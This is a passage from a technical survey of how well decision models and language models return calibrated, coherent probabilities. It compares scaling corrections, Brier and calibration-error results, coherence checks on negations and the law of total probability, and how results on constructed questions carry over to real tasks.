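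Porcedda fitted and scored the correction on the same items and describes no separate test set. Overfitting is less of a danger than usual because the formula has only two exponents and a scale factor, and because the fit predicts Choice from Score without using the true probabilities. The gain in overlap therefore didn't come from tuning the formula to the right answers. But every item shares the same templates and question wording, so it is unknown whether the curve holds for differently worded questions.

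### Why temperature scaling cannot make this correction

Temperature scaling divides a probability's log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), by a positive constant T. Log-odds are positive when p is above 0.5 and negative when it is below, and dividing by T never changes their sign. A returned probability of 0.632 has log-odds of 0.54. With T = 2, these fall to 0.27, which corresponds to a probability of 0.567. Larger values of T bring the result closer to 0.5 but never below it, so temperature scaling cannot correct 0.632 to 0.400, which has log-odds of −0.41.

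Temperature scaling can increase the error on the lower part of the curve. For a statement whose true probability is 0.20, the formula predicts a Choice probability of 0.30, and scaling with T = 2 raises it to 0.40.

A developer can solve the problem by also shifting the log-odds. Subtracting 1.25 from the returned log-odds and then dividing by 1.5 changes a returned 0.632 to 0.38. This rule agrees with Porcedda's correction to within 0.02 at corrected values of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. It has the same form as Platt scaling, a standard correction that makes no assumption about uncertainty. The improvement in overlap is therefore not evidence for a hidden third value, because a shift and rescaling would improve it nearly as much.

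In *TrialJev*, the correction for Jev also needed more than a temperature. The researchers used 2,233 labelled cases to choose a temperature of 1.9 and a weight for each answer, 1.921 for "eligible" and 0.655 for "excluded". With these settings, the corrected model accepts a patient whenever Jev's raw probability of "eligible" is above about 0.115. Accuracy on the test cases rose from 63.9% to 81.3%. A temperature alone would not have changed accuracy, because it never changes which of two options ranks first.

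Jev had given the positive answer too little probability in this task, but it gave "True" too much in Sys1Cal-v1. A shift that works for one question can therefore be in the wrong direction for another.

### Intern-Decision on 96 random processes

Zhu and colleagues compared Jev 1.13.0 with their own 4-billion-parameter model, Intern-Decision, on 96 cases with exact probabilities. Both models answered through Choice. Intern-Decision is a language model trained to fill in the blanks of a prepared form, and its option probabilities come from its token probabilities at those blanks. Zhu and colleagues also scored Intern-Decision after temperature scaling with T = 1.99, which they had fitted on separate data.

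The table shows the expected Brier score, where lower is better.

| Kind of case | Jev 1.13.0 | Intern-Decision | Intern-Decision, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single draws, some with impossible options | 0.490 | 0.483 | 0.421 |
| Combined events | 0.682 | 0.677 | 0.577 |
| Known history or hidden states | 0.657 | 0.711 | 0.613 |
| Everyday evidence, such as screening tests | 0.603 | 0.701 | 0.575 |
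| Puzzles, such as Monty Hall | 0.483 | 0.540 | 0.510 |
| Sequences and combinations | 0.657 | 0.656 | 0.605 |
| All 96 cases | 0.595 | 0.628 | 0.550 |

Most of each score is due to chance, which adds the same amount for every model (0.833 on a fair die), so only the differences between columns reflect the returned probabilities. No model can score better than the true probabilities, so their average score over the 96 cases must be 0.550 or less. At least 0.045 of Jev's score is therefore avoidable. If every question had two options, an error of 0.15 on each would add that much.

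Scaling improved the average in all six groups but not every answer. In the Monty Hall puzzle with an informed host, the prize is behind the other unopened door with probability 0.667. Intern-Decision returned 0.651 before scaling and 0.578 after. Jev returned 0.82.

Zhu and colleagues also report an expected ECE of 0.130 for Jev and 0.089 for the scaled Intern-Decision, but these two figures are not comparable. For Jev, they used a separate value that its interface calls "confidence" instead of the probability of the top option. *Can JEV Support Clinical Trial Criteria Assessment?* (2026) gives the documented formula for a Choice with K options:

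(highest probability − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

This value is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when Jev is certain. In the Monty Hall case it was 0.63, so the ECE calculation used an error of about 0.04 from the true 0.667, although the probability itself was off by 0.15. In other cases, using this value in place of the probability could make Jev look worse than it is. The Brier scores don't have this problem because they use the returned probabilities.

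The Brier scores thus favour the scaled Intern-Decision, but the test is small, and Zhu and colleagues themselves call it a pilot.

### Four options instead of two

A later test found much larger errors in Jev's Choice answers. Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *General Decision Models*, wrote 200 questions about a hidden label, which could be A, B, C or D. Half of the questions give only the number of cases with each label, so each label's true probability is its share of the cases. The other half add a clue, such as a signal that is more common with some labels than others, and the model has to update those shares using Bayes' rule.

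The researchers compared Jev with language models that write out their probabilities. They report the average error per option. When there are four options, doubling this error gives the total variation distance.

| Model | Mean TV, no clue | Mean TV, with clue |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.538 | 0.363 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, no reasoning | 0.262 | 0.348 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, no reasoning | 0.131 | 0.300 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, no reasoning | 0.041 | 0.197 |
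| Qwen3.5-4B, reasoning | 0.008 | 0.013 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning | 0.001 | 0.010 |

When the questions included no clue, Jev ranked the most likely label first on all 100 of them, but it gave that label an average probability of 0.894, when the true average was 0.356. Assigning 0.25 to every label would have been more accurate. At most three labels can have a true probability above 0.25, and the highest exceeded it by only 0.106 on average, so the mean total variation distance for that answer was at most 0.32.

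On questions with a clue, Jev ranked the most likely label first only 67 times. This was more than any model without reasoning, but the models with reasoning all did better, at 82 to 100. On these questions, Jev sometimes got the order of the labels wrong as well as their probabilities.

A missing "uncertain" share is a poor explanation for the results on questions without a clue. To raise 0.356 to 0.894, Jev would have to set aside a share of 0.60 and take all of it from the three less likely labels, which total only 0.644.

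Duan and colleagues also tested Jev on 10,938 ordinary labelled questions. Its ECE was 0.053, lower than that of every language model in the comparison, even though it gave the worst probabilities on questions about chance.

No single temperature would fix both. Lowering Jev's average answer without a clue to the true average would require a T of about 6.4, assuming the other three labels share the remaining probability equally. On an ordinary question with four options, the same T would lower a confidence of 0.97 to 0.41, although Jev's low ECE suggests that such high confidences are usually about right.

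Public tests of the newer version, Jev 1.14, don't settle whether TypeSafe has improved the Choice probabilities, because their questions have no known true probabilities. *OmniDecisionBench* used labelled images, and *Can JEV Support Clinical Trial Criteria Assessment?* used patient records.

### Do these questions ask for a probability?

All these scores treat the returned number as the probability that an option is correct. That is clearly fair for a Noul, which is defined as the probability of "yes".

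Porcedda's wording for Choice is less clear. The question is "What is the truth status of the following proposition?", and the only allowed answers are "False" and "True". A reader who knows only that A has a probability of 0.105 can't tell whether A is true, and neither answer lets the reader express that uncertainty. Zhu and colleagues instead ask the model to "predict the outcome" of a random process, which could be a request for its best guess. If so, Wagner and Abend's argument would apply to a language model that has to answer with one word: the best policy is to name the most likely outcome every time.

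But Choice returns a selected option along with the full distribution, so a program can use the selected option as the guess and the distribution for the chances. *JEV versus LLMs* found that the selected option was the most probable one in 99.987% of 517,039 answers. Almeida also says that all of Jev's answers come with calibrated probabilities and makes no exception for Choice.

The best-guess reading fits Sys1Cal-v1 less well than it fits the results of Duan and colleagues, where Jev put most of its probability on the most likely label, so the two tests may have exposed different faults. If Choice reported the best guess, "True" would get a probability near 0 whenever its true probability was below 0.5, but the fitted curve gives 0.63 when the true probability is 0.40.

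Score has a different problem because its question, "To what degree is the following proposition true?", suits statements that can be partly true, such as "the soup is hot". An event either happens or doesn't, so a literal answer would put probability only on the two ends of the scale. Jev could instead treat the levels as a scale of likelihood and put all the probability on one level, such as "Strongly true". Both answers can have nearly the same expected level, so the high average for Score doesn't show which question Jev was answering. This ambiguity matters because the proposed explanation uses the expected level from Score as the probability of "True".

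A cleaner comparison would avoid the words "true" and "false" in Choice. For a bag of 70 blue and 30 red marbles, a tester could ask what colour the drawn marble is, with "blue" and "red" as the options, and try both orders. If Choice then matched the Noul for "the marble is blue", the wording or order of the options would be the likely cause of the lean. If Choice still returned 0.93 for blue, the cause would more likely be how Jev produces Choice probabilities.

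## Whether equivalent and related questions get consistent probabilities

A tester can find wrong probabilities without knowing the true ones by asking a model about the same event more than once. The model should give the same probability for equivalent renderings of a question, such as a table and a sentence that describe the same bag of marbles. Its answers to related questions, such as whether a marble is blue and whether it isn't, should be coherent, meaning that together they satisfy the rules of probability.

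### The rules that connect the answers

For any event A,

P(A) + P(not A) = 1

If exactly one of A, B and C must happen, as when a marble has to be blue, red or green,

P(A) + P(B) + P(C) = 1 and P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B)

The law of total probability connects an event with the different ways it can come about:

P(A) = P(B) · P(A given B) + P(not B) · P(A given not B)

Suppose someone flips a fair coin to choose between two bags and then draws a marble from the chosen bag. In the first bag 80% of the marbles are blue, and in the second 20% are. Let A be the event that the marble is blue and B the event that it came from the first bag. A model returns P(B) = 0.5, P(A given B) = 0.8 and P(A given not B) = 0.2. These answers imply that P(A) is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. But when the tester asks for P(A) directly, the model returns 0.65.

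A program with a threshold of 0.6 would act on the direct answer but not on the calculated one. In this example, the direct answer must be wrong because the question gives all the other numbers. If the model had to estimate those numbers from evidence, the tester couldn't tell which answer was wrong. For example, 0.65 would be coherent with the two conditional answers if P(B) were 0.75.

### What a contradiction proves

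True probabilities based on the same information always obey the rules of probability. If a model's answers break a rule, at least one answer is wrong, and the size of the gap limits how accurate the answers can be. For example, if a model returns 0.70 for "blue" and 0.45 for "not blue", the sum is 1.15 instead of 1. The two errors therefore add up to at least 0.15, whatever the true probability is, and at least one of them is 0.075 or more.

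In *ConTestS*, Wagner, Slavutsky and Abend (2024) test whether language models' token probabilities are consistent. The probability that two missing words are a particular pair should not depend on which word the model fills in first, but it did in every model they examined. They conclude that at least one of the estimates from the two orders must be miscalibrated.

That conclusion is too strong if calibration only means matching frequencies across a group of questions. Take the model that returned 0.70 for blue on both the 55-blue and the 85-blue bag, and suppose it returns the true probabilities of red, 0.45 and 0.15. Its answers about each color are perfectly calibrated over an even mix of the two bags. But its probabilities for blue and red add up to 1.15 for the first bag and 0.85 for the second, so the coherence check detects an error that no calibration test of this kind could find.

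Coherent answers can still be wrong. If the true probabilities of A and not A are 0.4 and 0.6, a model that returns 0.7 and 0.3 passes the check because its answers sum to 1, but each is off by 0.3. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) describes an extreme case with three exclusive labels. A model that always returns 1/3 for "the label is X" and 2/3 for "the label is not X" obeys every coherence rule, but its answers contain no information about the question.

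### One problem in several formats

Porcedda compared the answers to different renderings of each problem in Sys1Cal-v1. The table shows the total variation distance (TV) between the averaged answers.

| Output | Mean TV between two renderings | Largest TV within a problem, averaged over problems |
|---|---|---|
| Jev, Noul | 0.044 | 0.079 |
| Jev, Score (expected level) | 0.066 | 0.116 |
| Jev, Choice | 0.100 | 0.181 |
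| SemIf, Choice | 0.117 | 0.194 |

Noul was both the most accurate and the most stable of Jev's answer types on this dataset. With Choice, rewriting a table as a sentence could easily move a probability across a program's threshold.

The consistency check still misses most of the error. If two answers to the same problem are 0.100 apart, their average error must be at least 0.050. Choice's mean error was 0.236, so different renderings of a problem must mostly have been wrong in the same direction.

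### One rule in several wordings

Sharma and colleagues measured how rewording a question changes a model's accuracy. They wrote a ticket-priority rule in a standard wording and five paraphrases, and tested each on the same 500 tickets. Jev's accuracy was 70.8% with the worst wording and 94.6% with the best, so a benchmark that used only one of those two wordings could have reported either figure.

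The table also shows how often the top-ranked level changed between wordings and how much the whole distribution changed, as measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This divergence is zero when two distributions are identical.

| Model | Median accuracy | Range | Top level changed | Mean divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13.0 | 0.874 | 0.708–0.946 | 21% | 0.105 |
| Kev 9B | 0.565 | 0.476–0.660 | 34% | 0.048 |
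| Kev 4B | 0.446 | 0.382–0.528 | 29% | 0.018 |
| Kev 0.8B | 0.282 | 0.236–0.358 | 35% | 0.007 |

The smallest Kev model changed its top answer more often than Jev did, but its probabilities hardly changed, while Jev's changed much more. The Kev model's leading levels probably had similar probabilities, so a tiny change could put a different one first. A tester measuring how stable the probabilities are therefore has to compare them directly, because changes in accuracy or in the top answer can be misleading.

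Rewording mattered less on easier questions, such as detecting phishing, where Jev's accuracy stayed between 98.4% and 99.8%. The order of the options also had little effect. With six options in random order, Jev picked the first one 17.9% of the time, compared with the 16.7% expected by chance.

Sharma and colleagues also wrote three adversarial wordings of the priority rule, which lowered Jev's accuracy further. One adds the hint that most tickets are routine, "so 1 is the typical answer." This hint shouldn't change the answer. However, all three wordings also shorten or omit the definitions of urgency that the standard wording gives in full, so some of the lost accuracy may come from missing information.

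### Statements, negations and exclusive labels

Li and colleagues tested related questions on 160 items from two public datasets. For 100 of them, the task is to judge whether one sentence makes another definitely true, definitely false or neither. For the other 60, the task is to judge whether passages from a medical paper support answering the research question "yes", "no" or "maybe". Every question states that exactly one of the three labels applies.

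For each label X, the researchers asked three yes/no questions: whether the label is X, whether it is not X, and whether it is one of the other two. They also asked a Choice question about which label applies. They compared Jev 1.13 with the language model Qwen3.8-27B, whose reasoning was switched off, and obtained Qwen's probabilities in two ways. They collected its stated probabilities only for the first two kinds of question.

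| Check | Jev | Qwen, token probabilities | Qwen, stated probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean gap between P(X) + P(not X) and 1 | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Average of P(X) + P(not X) | 1.05 | 0.74 | 1.05 |
| Pairs with "yes" to both, out of 480 | 31 | 4 | 47 |
| Pairs with "no" to both, out of 480 | 1 | 196 | 10 |
| Average sum of P(X) over the three labels | 1.14 | 0.71 | 1.03 |
| Mean gap between P(Y or Z) and P(Y) + P(Z) | 0.138 | 0.158 | not tested |
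| Mean gap between yes/no and Choice for one label | 0.091 | 0.131 | not tested |

Jev was the more coherent model on most of these checks, but its answers still contradicted one another. Answers varied slightly when the researchers repeated identical requests, but that variation would explain a gap of only about 0.013 between P(X) + P(not X) and 1, and Jev's gap was five times as large.

A confident model has an advantage in this test because answers near 0 and 1 leave little room for a gap. To account for this, Li and colleagues compared the models on the 253 pairs where Jev's probability for "the label is X" was within 0.10 of Qwen's token probability. The mean gap on these pairs was 0.028 for Jev and 0.257 for Qwen, so confidence doesn't explain Jev's lead.

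Qwen's results differed considerably between the two readouts. Its token probabilities were often low for both a statement and its negation, while its stated probabilities were more often high for both. This check was also easy to pass with the stated probabilities, because 70% of them were either 0.05 or 0.95, which add up to 1. Their sum differed from 1 by more than 0.1 in 11.9% of pairs, compared with 19.0% for Jev, but Qwen's errors in those pairs were larger.

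Jev's answers to these questions show a bias, even though nobody knows the true probability for any item. Exactly one of three labels applies, so the probabilities of "the label is X" over the three questions must average 1/3. Jev's averaged 0.380, so its yes/no answers about single labels lean towards "yes". This excess of 0.047 per question is why the three probabilities sum to 1.14 instead of 1.

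A developer who asks a separate Noul about each of several mutually exclusive options therefore can't treat the answers as a distribution. Dividing the answers by their sum made them add up to 1 but left them just as far from the Choice probabilities, with a mean gap of 0.096.

Asking all ten questions in one request made no difference to Jev's coherence. Deußer and colleagues had found a much higher calibration error when a request contained several Nouls. The result from Li and colleagues suggests that the questions themselves caused that error, rather than the number in the request, although the datasets differed.

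Some of Jev's incoherence may come from the wording of the questions rather than their logic. "The label is not X" and "the label is either Y or Z" describe the same event, yet Jev's probabilities for them differed by 0.060 on average, nearly as large as the mean gap for negations.

The size of the gap also depends on the task. Sharma and colleagues asked decision models whether a customer was angry and whether the customer was calm, "i.e. NOT expressing anger". The sum of Jev's two probabilities differed from 1 by an average of only 0.015. For the English version of LAYA, the difference was 0.604, because it mostly answered the second question as if it were the first.

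On phishing emails, Jev missed by 0.23 when the opposite question was "Is it safe to treat this message as genuine?", and its accuracy fell from 99% to 76%. That question is not an exact negation, since a cautious reader could think an email is probably legitimate but not safe to trust.

### Testing frontier models on the law of total probability

Language models have little trouble with some rules of probability. For example, the probability that two things are both true can never exceed the probability of either one, and five language models in *OptimismBench* (2026) broke this rule in 0% to 10% of English test cases. The law of total probability is harder to follow because the model has to combine several estimates.

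*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tests whether frontier models obey the law of total probability when they have to infer one of the events from evidence. The paper responds to Scientist AI, a predictor proposed by the research organisation LawZero that can answer directly or by averaging over possible explanations. The two methods give the same answer only if the predictor's probabilities obey the law.

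In one item, three sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close. Careful sources are right 85% of the time and careless ones 55%. The prompt gives the share of careful sources, the sources' track records and how often such claims are true. In separate conversations, the model estimates the probability that the plant will close, the probability that a source called the Gazette is careful, and the probability of closure if the Gazette is careful or careless. The true probabilities satisfy the law:

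0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

Potash released 1,500 similar synthetic items, which also cover faulty machines and battery tests. Another 1,698 items come from 849 claims in HoVer, a dataset of claims that each combine several facts. A language model split these claims into parts and replaced the names with invented ones so the tested models could not answer from memory. Some items give every number, while others use words such as "usually" instead. A program computed the exact answer to each item from the numbers used to generate it.

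The comparison of seven models used a sample of 95 items, or 1,590 prompts per model. Potash measured the gap, in log-odds, between a model's direct answer and the answer implied by its other answers. In the example with two bags, a probability of 0.65 has log-odds of 0.62 and a probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, so the gap is 0.62.

| Model | Mean gap, log-odds | Mean gap, percentage points |
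|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 1.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 2.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 3.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 3.5 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 4.9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 6.1 |

This sample is too small to establish most of the differences between neighbouring models. The mean gap depended heavily on the kind of item. On synthetic items that gave all the numbers, it was at most 0.055 for every model. On HoVer items with verbal descriptions, it was 0.16 for GPT-6.1 Sol, 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku.

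The models that reasoned longer were not more coherent. GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus used about 400 and 500 reasoning tokens per answer, while Grok, GLM and Gemini used between 4,400 and 7,200 and had larger gaps.

Potash also asked some items in three wordings to separate gaps that vary with the wording from gaps that persist. GLM and Gemini had the same mean gap. After a correction for wording, the persistent part was 0.28 for Gemini and 0.11 for GLM, and GLM's margin of error included zero. Averaging answers over several wordings should therefore help GLM more than Gemini.

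### How often incoherence and error occur together

Potash compares the average error of coherent answers with that of incoherent answers, but does not count the answers that were both incoherent and wrong. Some items allow two checks of the law, so each model has 130 checks. The table shows the error of the direct answer in log-odds and an estimate of how much of each model's total error falls in each group.

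| Model | Checks with gap up to 0.1 | Mean error | Share of total error | Checks with gap above 0.5 | Mean error | Share of total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94 | 0.25 | 53% | 2 | 0.56 | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91 | 0.24 | 44% | 4 | 0.65 | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 91 | 0.29 | 55% | 16 | 0.75 | 25% |
| Grok 4.7 | 73 | 0.24 | 29% | 20 | 1.15 | 38% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 63 | 0.41 | 27% | 25 | 1.68 | 44% |
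| GLM 5.3 | 59 | 0.21 | 23% | 26 | 0.85 | 41% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 53 | 0.34 | 28% | 32 | 0.89 | 44% |

Across all seven models, 14% of the checks had a gap above 0.5. The direct answers in these checks had two to five times as much error as those in the coherent group. Within each model, larger gaps went with larger errors (rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62).

Part of this relationship is guaranteed, because if the direct answer and the implied one differ by more than 0.5, they can't both be within 0.25 of the truth.

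The check is less useful for the most coherent models. More than half of GPT-6.1 Sol's total error was in answers with a gap of 0.1 or less, where a tester without the exact answers would have seen nothing wrong. Some of this error may come from interpretation. When an item says "usually", the exact answer depends on a hidden number, so a model that assumes a different number can be coherent and reasonable but still be marked wrong.

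A large gap also doesn't show which answer to keep. In one item about 300 batteries, Potash asked for the probability that a battery would keep most of its capacity if it were charged slowly, whichever production line it came from. DeepSeek answered 0.67, the share among the batteries that technicians had actually charged slowly. That share was too high because too many of those batteries came from the line that did better with slow charging. DeepSeek's separate answers about the two lines were all correct and implied the true probability, 0.605.

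Replacing every direct answer with the implied one would still be a mistake. When the two differed by more than 0.5, the implied answer was closer to the truth in 64% of Gemini's checks but only 28% of Haiku's. A developer without exact answers can use a large gap to send a case to a person, but not to correct the probability automatically.

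## How far results on constructed questions carry over to real ones

The tests so far have mostly used marbles, invented events and simulated companies. Developers who want to use a model on emails or loan applications have good reason to doubt that the results apply to those tasks.

### Reading and arithmetic instead of uncertainty

A question about a bag of 70 blue and 30 red marbles contains all the information a model needs to answer it. Real questions usually leave some of it out. For example, a bank may give a model some of a company's accounts and ask whether the company will default. The model then has to estimate how often companies with similar accounts default, and it may do this badly even if it always gets the marble probabilities right.

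Withholding the rule, as Dai and colleagues do, partly answers this objection, because the model has to work out from earlier cases how the facts relate to the outcome, as the bank's model would. But the rule is invented, so knowledge of real companies helps only where the rule resembles the real world, and it can hurt where it doesn't. A low score could also mean that the model failed to find the rule in 25 memos, which is a different weakness from misjudging real companies.

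*Evaluating language models as risk scores* (Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) distinguishes tasks where the question determines the answer from tasks where the information given leaves the outcome open. Most benchmarks are of the first kind, as are exam questions. An accurate model should be confident on these, so its calibration is hard to separate from its accuracy. The constructed marble draw and the bank's loan default are both of the second kind, where even the best possible model should often return probabilities near the middle.

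Sun and colleagues defend constructed problems on the grounds that if a model reasons badly when the prompt supplies all the evidence and the costs, users should be cautious about trusting it in messier cases. The reverse does not follow, because doing well on questions about marbles is weak evidence that a model can predict defaults.

Jev was far too confident on Duan and colleagues' four-label questions, yet on ordinary labelled questions it had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than the language models they tested. This is probably because most of the ordinary questions had a clear answer, so probabilities near 1 were usually about right. If so, Jev's overconfidence is more of a concern for questions with uncertain outcomes, such as loan defaults, than for exam questions.

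### Two firms with different rates of spam

Molas argues that no general-purpose model can be calibrated for all its users. Jev returns the same probability for the same email and prompt, whichever firm sends the request. But the share of such emails that are spam can differ between firms, even if they define spam the same way.

Suppose the phrase "final notice" appears in 20% of spam and 2% of legitimate email at each of two firms, and an email offers no other clue. Spam makes up 10% of all email at firm A and 60% at firm B.

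| Out of 1,000 emails | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 100 | 600 |
| Spam with the phrase | 20 | 120 |
| Legitimate email with the phrase | 18 | 8 |
| Probability of spam, given the phrase | 20/38 = 0.53 | 120/128 = 0.94 |

A model that returns 0.53 is right for firm A but 0.41 too low for firm B. If its training data contained equal amounts of email from both firms, 140 of every 166 emails with the phrase would be spam. A model calibrated on that data would return 0.84, which is wrong for both firms. More training wouldn't help, because nothing in the email shows which firm received it.

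Bayes' rule also shows how to correct the error:

odds of spam, given the phrase = odds of spam before reading × (0.20 / 0.02)

The phrase multiplies the odds of spam by 10 at both firms, but the starting odds are 1 to 9 at firm A and 3 to 2 at firm B, which is 13.5 times as high. If the model's probability is right for firm A, firm B can convert it to odds and multiply by 13.5 to get its own probability of 0.94. But a customer usually doesn't know what spam rate is implicit in a hosted model's answers, and the phrase may change the odds by different amounts at different firms. Molas therefore recommends fitting Platt scaling to a few hundred labelled examples from the firm's own data.

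This argument is correct about the emails, but it doesn't apply to a question that states everything relevant. Without a spam rate, the email has no single true probability, just as the support ticket had none after the researchers deleted the account type. But a tester can state in the prompt that 60% of this firm's email is spam, and how often the phrase appears in spam and in other email. The answer is then 0.94, whoever sends the request, so a difference between populations can't explain why a model returns 0.53.

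Molas concedes the same point, citing a user's report that Jev gave a fair coin a 0.92 probability of landing heads. Molas considers this worse than a mismatch between populations, because the prompt contains the true probability.

An experiment by Sharma and colleagues seems to contradict Molas, but Jev could have produced its results without knowing what share of customers were angry. They resampled their support tickets so that 20%, 50% or 80% of the customers were angry, and Jev's average probability of anger was 0.23, 0.50 and 0.77. Jev would produce the same averages if it gave every angry ticket 0.95 and every calm ticket 0.05 in all three samples. For example, 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.23. Its accuracy was 100% each time, so the text was enough to tell angry customers from calm ones. The rate matters for ambiguous cases, such as the "final notice" emails.

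A developer can reduce the problem by describing the population in the prompt. Cruz and colleagues begin every prompt by saying that the data describe a respondent to a 2018 survey of US residents, because one set of scores generally can't be calibrated to several populations at once. Constructed questions can test whether a model properly uses a stated rate. Jev made large errors on the questions by Duan and colleagues that combine shares with a clue, which suggests that stating the spam rate might not be enough.

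### Narrow templates and training for the test

A program can generate thousands of questions from a few dozen templates, which makes the test look larger than it is. A developer who has the program can also train a model on its output.

Sharma and colleagues show how easily this could happen. They trained DistilBERT, a small language model from 2019, on tickets and emails that their own programs had generated from a different random seed. It then answered every test question correctly, including the priority question, on which Jev had made mistakes.

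Part of the danger was that test texts also appeared in the training data. Of the 500 phishing emails in the test, 273 appeared word for word among the 6,000 generated for training, and 493 did when differences in digits were ignored. The researchers removed all such matches before training, which left 2,070 emails, and the model still got everything right. They had to remove only 23 of the 6,000 training tickets. The model must therefore have learned the patterns of the templates, not just individual texts.

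Sharma and colleagues use this result to show that their questions are solvable. It also shows that a model can score perfectly without being able to apply a stated rule, because DistilBERT saw only the ticket or email and never the question. A tester could expose such a model by changing the rule. If anger lowered the priority instead of raising it, the model would keep giving its old answers even though the correct ones had changed.

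A model trained on thousands of screening-test problems may have learned which numbers to multiply in one familiar layout. To guard against this, the tester can take a problem with two scans, keep the layout, and make the second scan a copy of the first. The second scan then adds no information, so the usual multiplication gives the wrong answer. Keeping whole families of problems secret is safer still, since new numbers in a published family offer little protection. Neither precaution makes the questions resemble real requests, so some researchers start from real material instead.

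### Estimating true probabilities from human labels

Researchers can ask many people the same question and treat the shares of their answers as probabilities. CIFAR-10H does this for photographs, and ChaosNLI does it for judgments about whether one sentence follows from another. Dai and colleagues object that such shares come from a limited number of labels and can depend on how the researchers collected them. With 40 independent yes/no answers and a true share of 0.50, the margin of error is about 0.15, which is larger than many of the differences between models.

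The error in the human reference distribution is much greater when there are many possible answers. In *Predict the Next Word*, Ilia and Aziz (2024) used 2,687 unfinished passages, for each of which about 40 people had suggested the next word. When they split the people into two groups, the average total variation distance (TV) between the groups' distributions was 0.42. The models they tested, all from 2022 or earlier, were further from the human answers, at 0.64 for GPT-2 and 0.76 for an early version of ChatGPT. Those models are old, but the problem with the reference remains, because the 0.42 comes from the human answers alone.

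The study also shows how ECE fails when several answers are reasonable. Ilia and Aziz used the most common human answer as the correct label and calculated an ECE of 0.60 for the human distribution itself and 0.20 for GPT-2. The most common word always matched the label, but on average only about 40% of people had chosen it, so the spread of human answers showed up as severe underconfidence.

More labels would reduce the sampling error but wouldn't settle what the labels measure. If 60% of people say that one sentence follows from another, then 0.60 is the probability that a randomly chosen person says so, which may differ from the probability that the sentence follows. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Always Tell Me The Odds*, note that researchers still dispute whether such disagreement reflects real uncertainty or labelling mistakes. They prefer to judge probabilities partly by the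 decisions those probabilities support.

### Estimating them from records

Records of what happened avoid the problem of opinion. Cruz and colleagues use the American Community Survey, which covers about 3.2 million people. They describe a person's age, education, work and other characteristics to a model and ask, for example, whether the person earned more than $50,000 in the past year. Only some people who fit the description did, so the description leaves the answer uncertain, as with a marble draw.

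For a short description, the share of matching people who earned more than $50,000 is a good estimate of the true probability. If 400 people match and 30% of them earned more than $50,000, the margin of error is about 0.045. But the number of matches falls quickly as descriptions get longer. Ten characteristics with five possible values each have nearly 10 million combinations, three times the number of people in the survey.

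Cruz and colleagues instead group people by the model's score and calculate ECE with ten bins. They use real outcomes, but the method can detect only errors that remain after averaging over each group.

The 178 questions in *OpenEstimate*, by Renda, Ross and Andreas, are about groups instead of individuals. They cover quantities such as the average funding of companies outside the technology sector with more than 10 employees. The answers come from datasets on salaries, company finance and health. Most of the groups are defined by random combinations of up to three conditions, so a model is unlikely to have seen the answers in print.

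The reference value is the average among matching records. To limit its error, Renda and colleagues skip groups that are too small and keep a condition only if the group's average differs from the overall average by more than one standard error. The second rule is lenient, because chance alone produces a difference this large about a third of the time.

They ask each model for a distribution over the unknown quantity and compare its centre with an estimate from a few randomly chosen records. OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025, was closer than an estimate from five records on 37% of the salary questions, 51% of the finance questions and 74% of the health questions. With 30 records, those figures were 9%, 51% and 38%. Its knowledge of salaries was therefore less informative than five records, and questions about marbles could not have revealed this weakness.

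*OpenEstimate* tests a model's uncertainty about a quantity, which is not quite the same as testing its option probabilities. Some of the quantities are proportions, such as the rate of a disease in a group, which is also the probability that a randomly chosen member has the disease. One model could estimate the rate at exactly 10%, while another gives a range from 2% to 25% with an average of 10%. Both should give a probability of 0.10 for a randomly chosen member. A test of option probabilities needs only that 0.10, and would miss the difference in uncertainty that *OpenEstimate* measures.

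### Whether good scores carry over

At least one fault, giving probabilities that are too extreme, appears in tests with both constructed and real questions. Lovering and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models gave far too much probability to one number when the prompt described a random draw. Cruz and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models' answer probabilities were also too extreme on the survey questions. These results suggest the fault wasn't limited to questions about random draws, but both studies tested models from 2024 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about current ones. They also don't show that the models with the largest errors on one kind of question had the largest errors on the other.

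The closest evidence on that point comes from *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026), which had language models forecast events in Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations compete. Each model read a report on the state of a game at turn 60 and answered questions such as whether a civilisation would have more than 25 cities at turn 240. The researchers then let the game continue and calculated Brier scores from the outcomes.

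Thirty of the models, the newest from late 2025, also had scores on ForecastBench, which tests forecasts of real events. The table shows the rank correlation between the two sets of Brier scores, which would be 1 if the models ranked in the same order on both. It also shows how closely the game scores followed a general index of AI capability.

| Turns ahead | Game and real forecasts | Game forecasts and general capability |
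|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 150 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| 210 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| All seven horizons | 0.43 | 0.48 |

Models that forecast the game well also tended to forecast real events well, but this could simply be because more capable models do better at both. Lee and colleagues report a correlation of 0.68 between capability and scores on the real forecasts. Removing the influence of capability from the overall correlation gives

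(0.43 − 0.48 × 0.68) / √((1 − 0.48²)(1 − 0.68²)) ≈ 0.16

The same calculation gives about 0.35 for the shortest horizon. These figures are rough because the three correlations come from slightly different sets of models. With about 30 models, a value of 0.16 is compatible with no relationship or with one as strong as 0.5.

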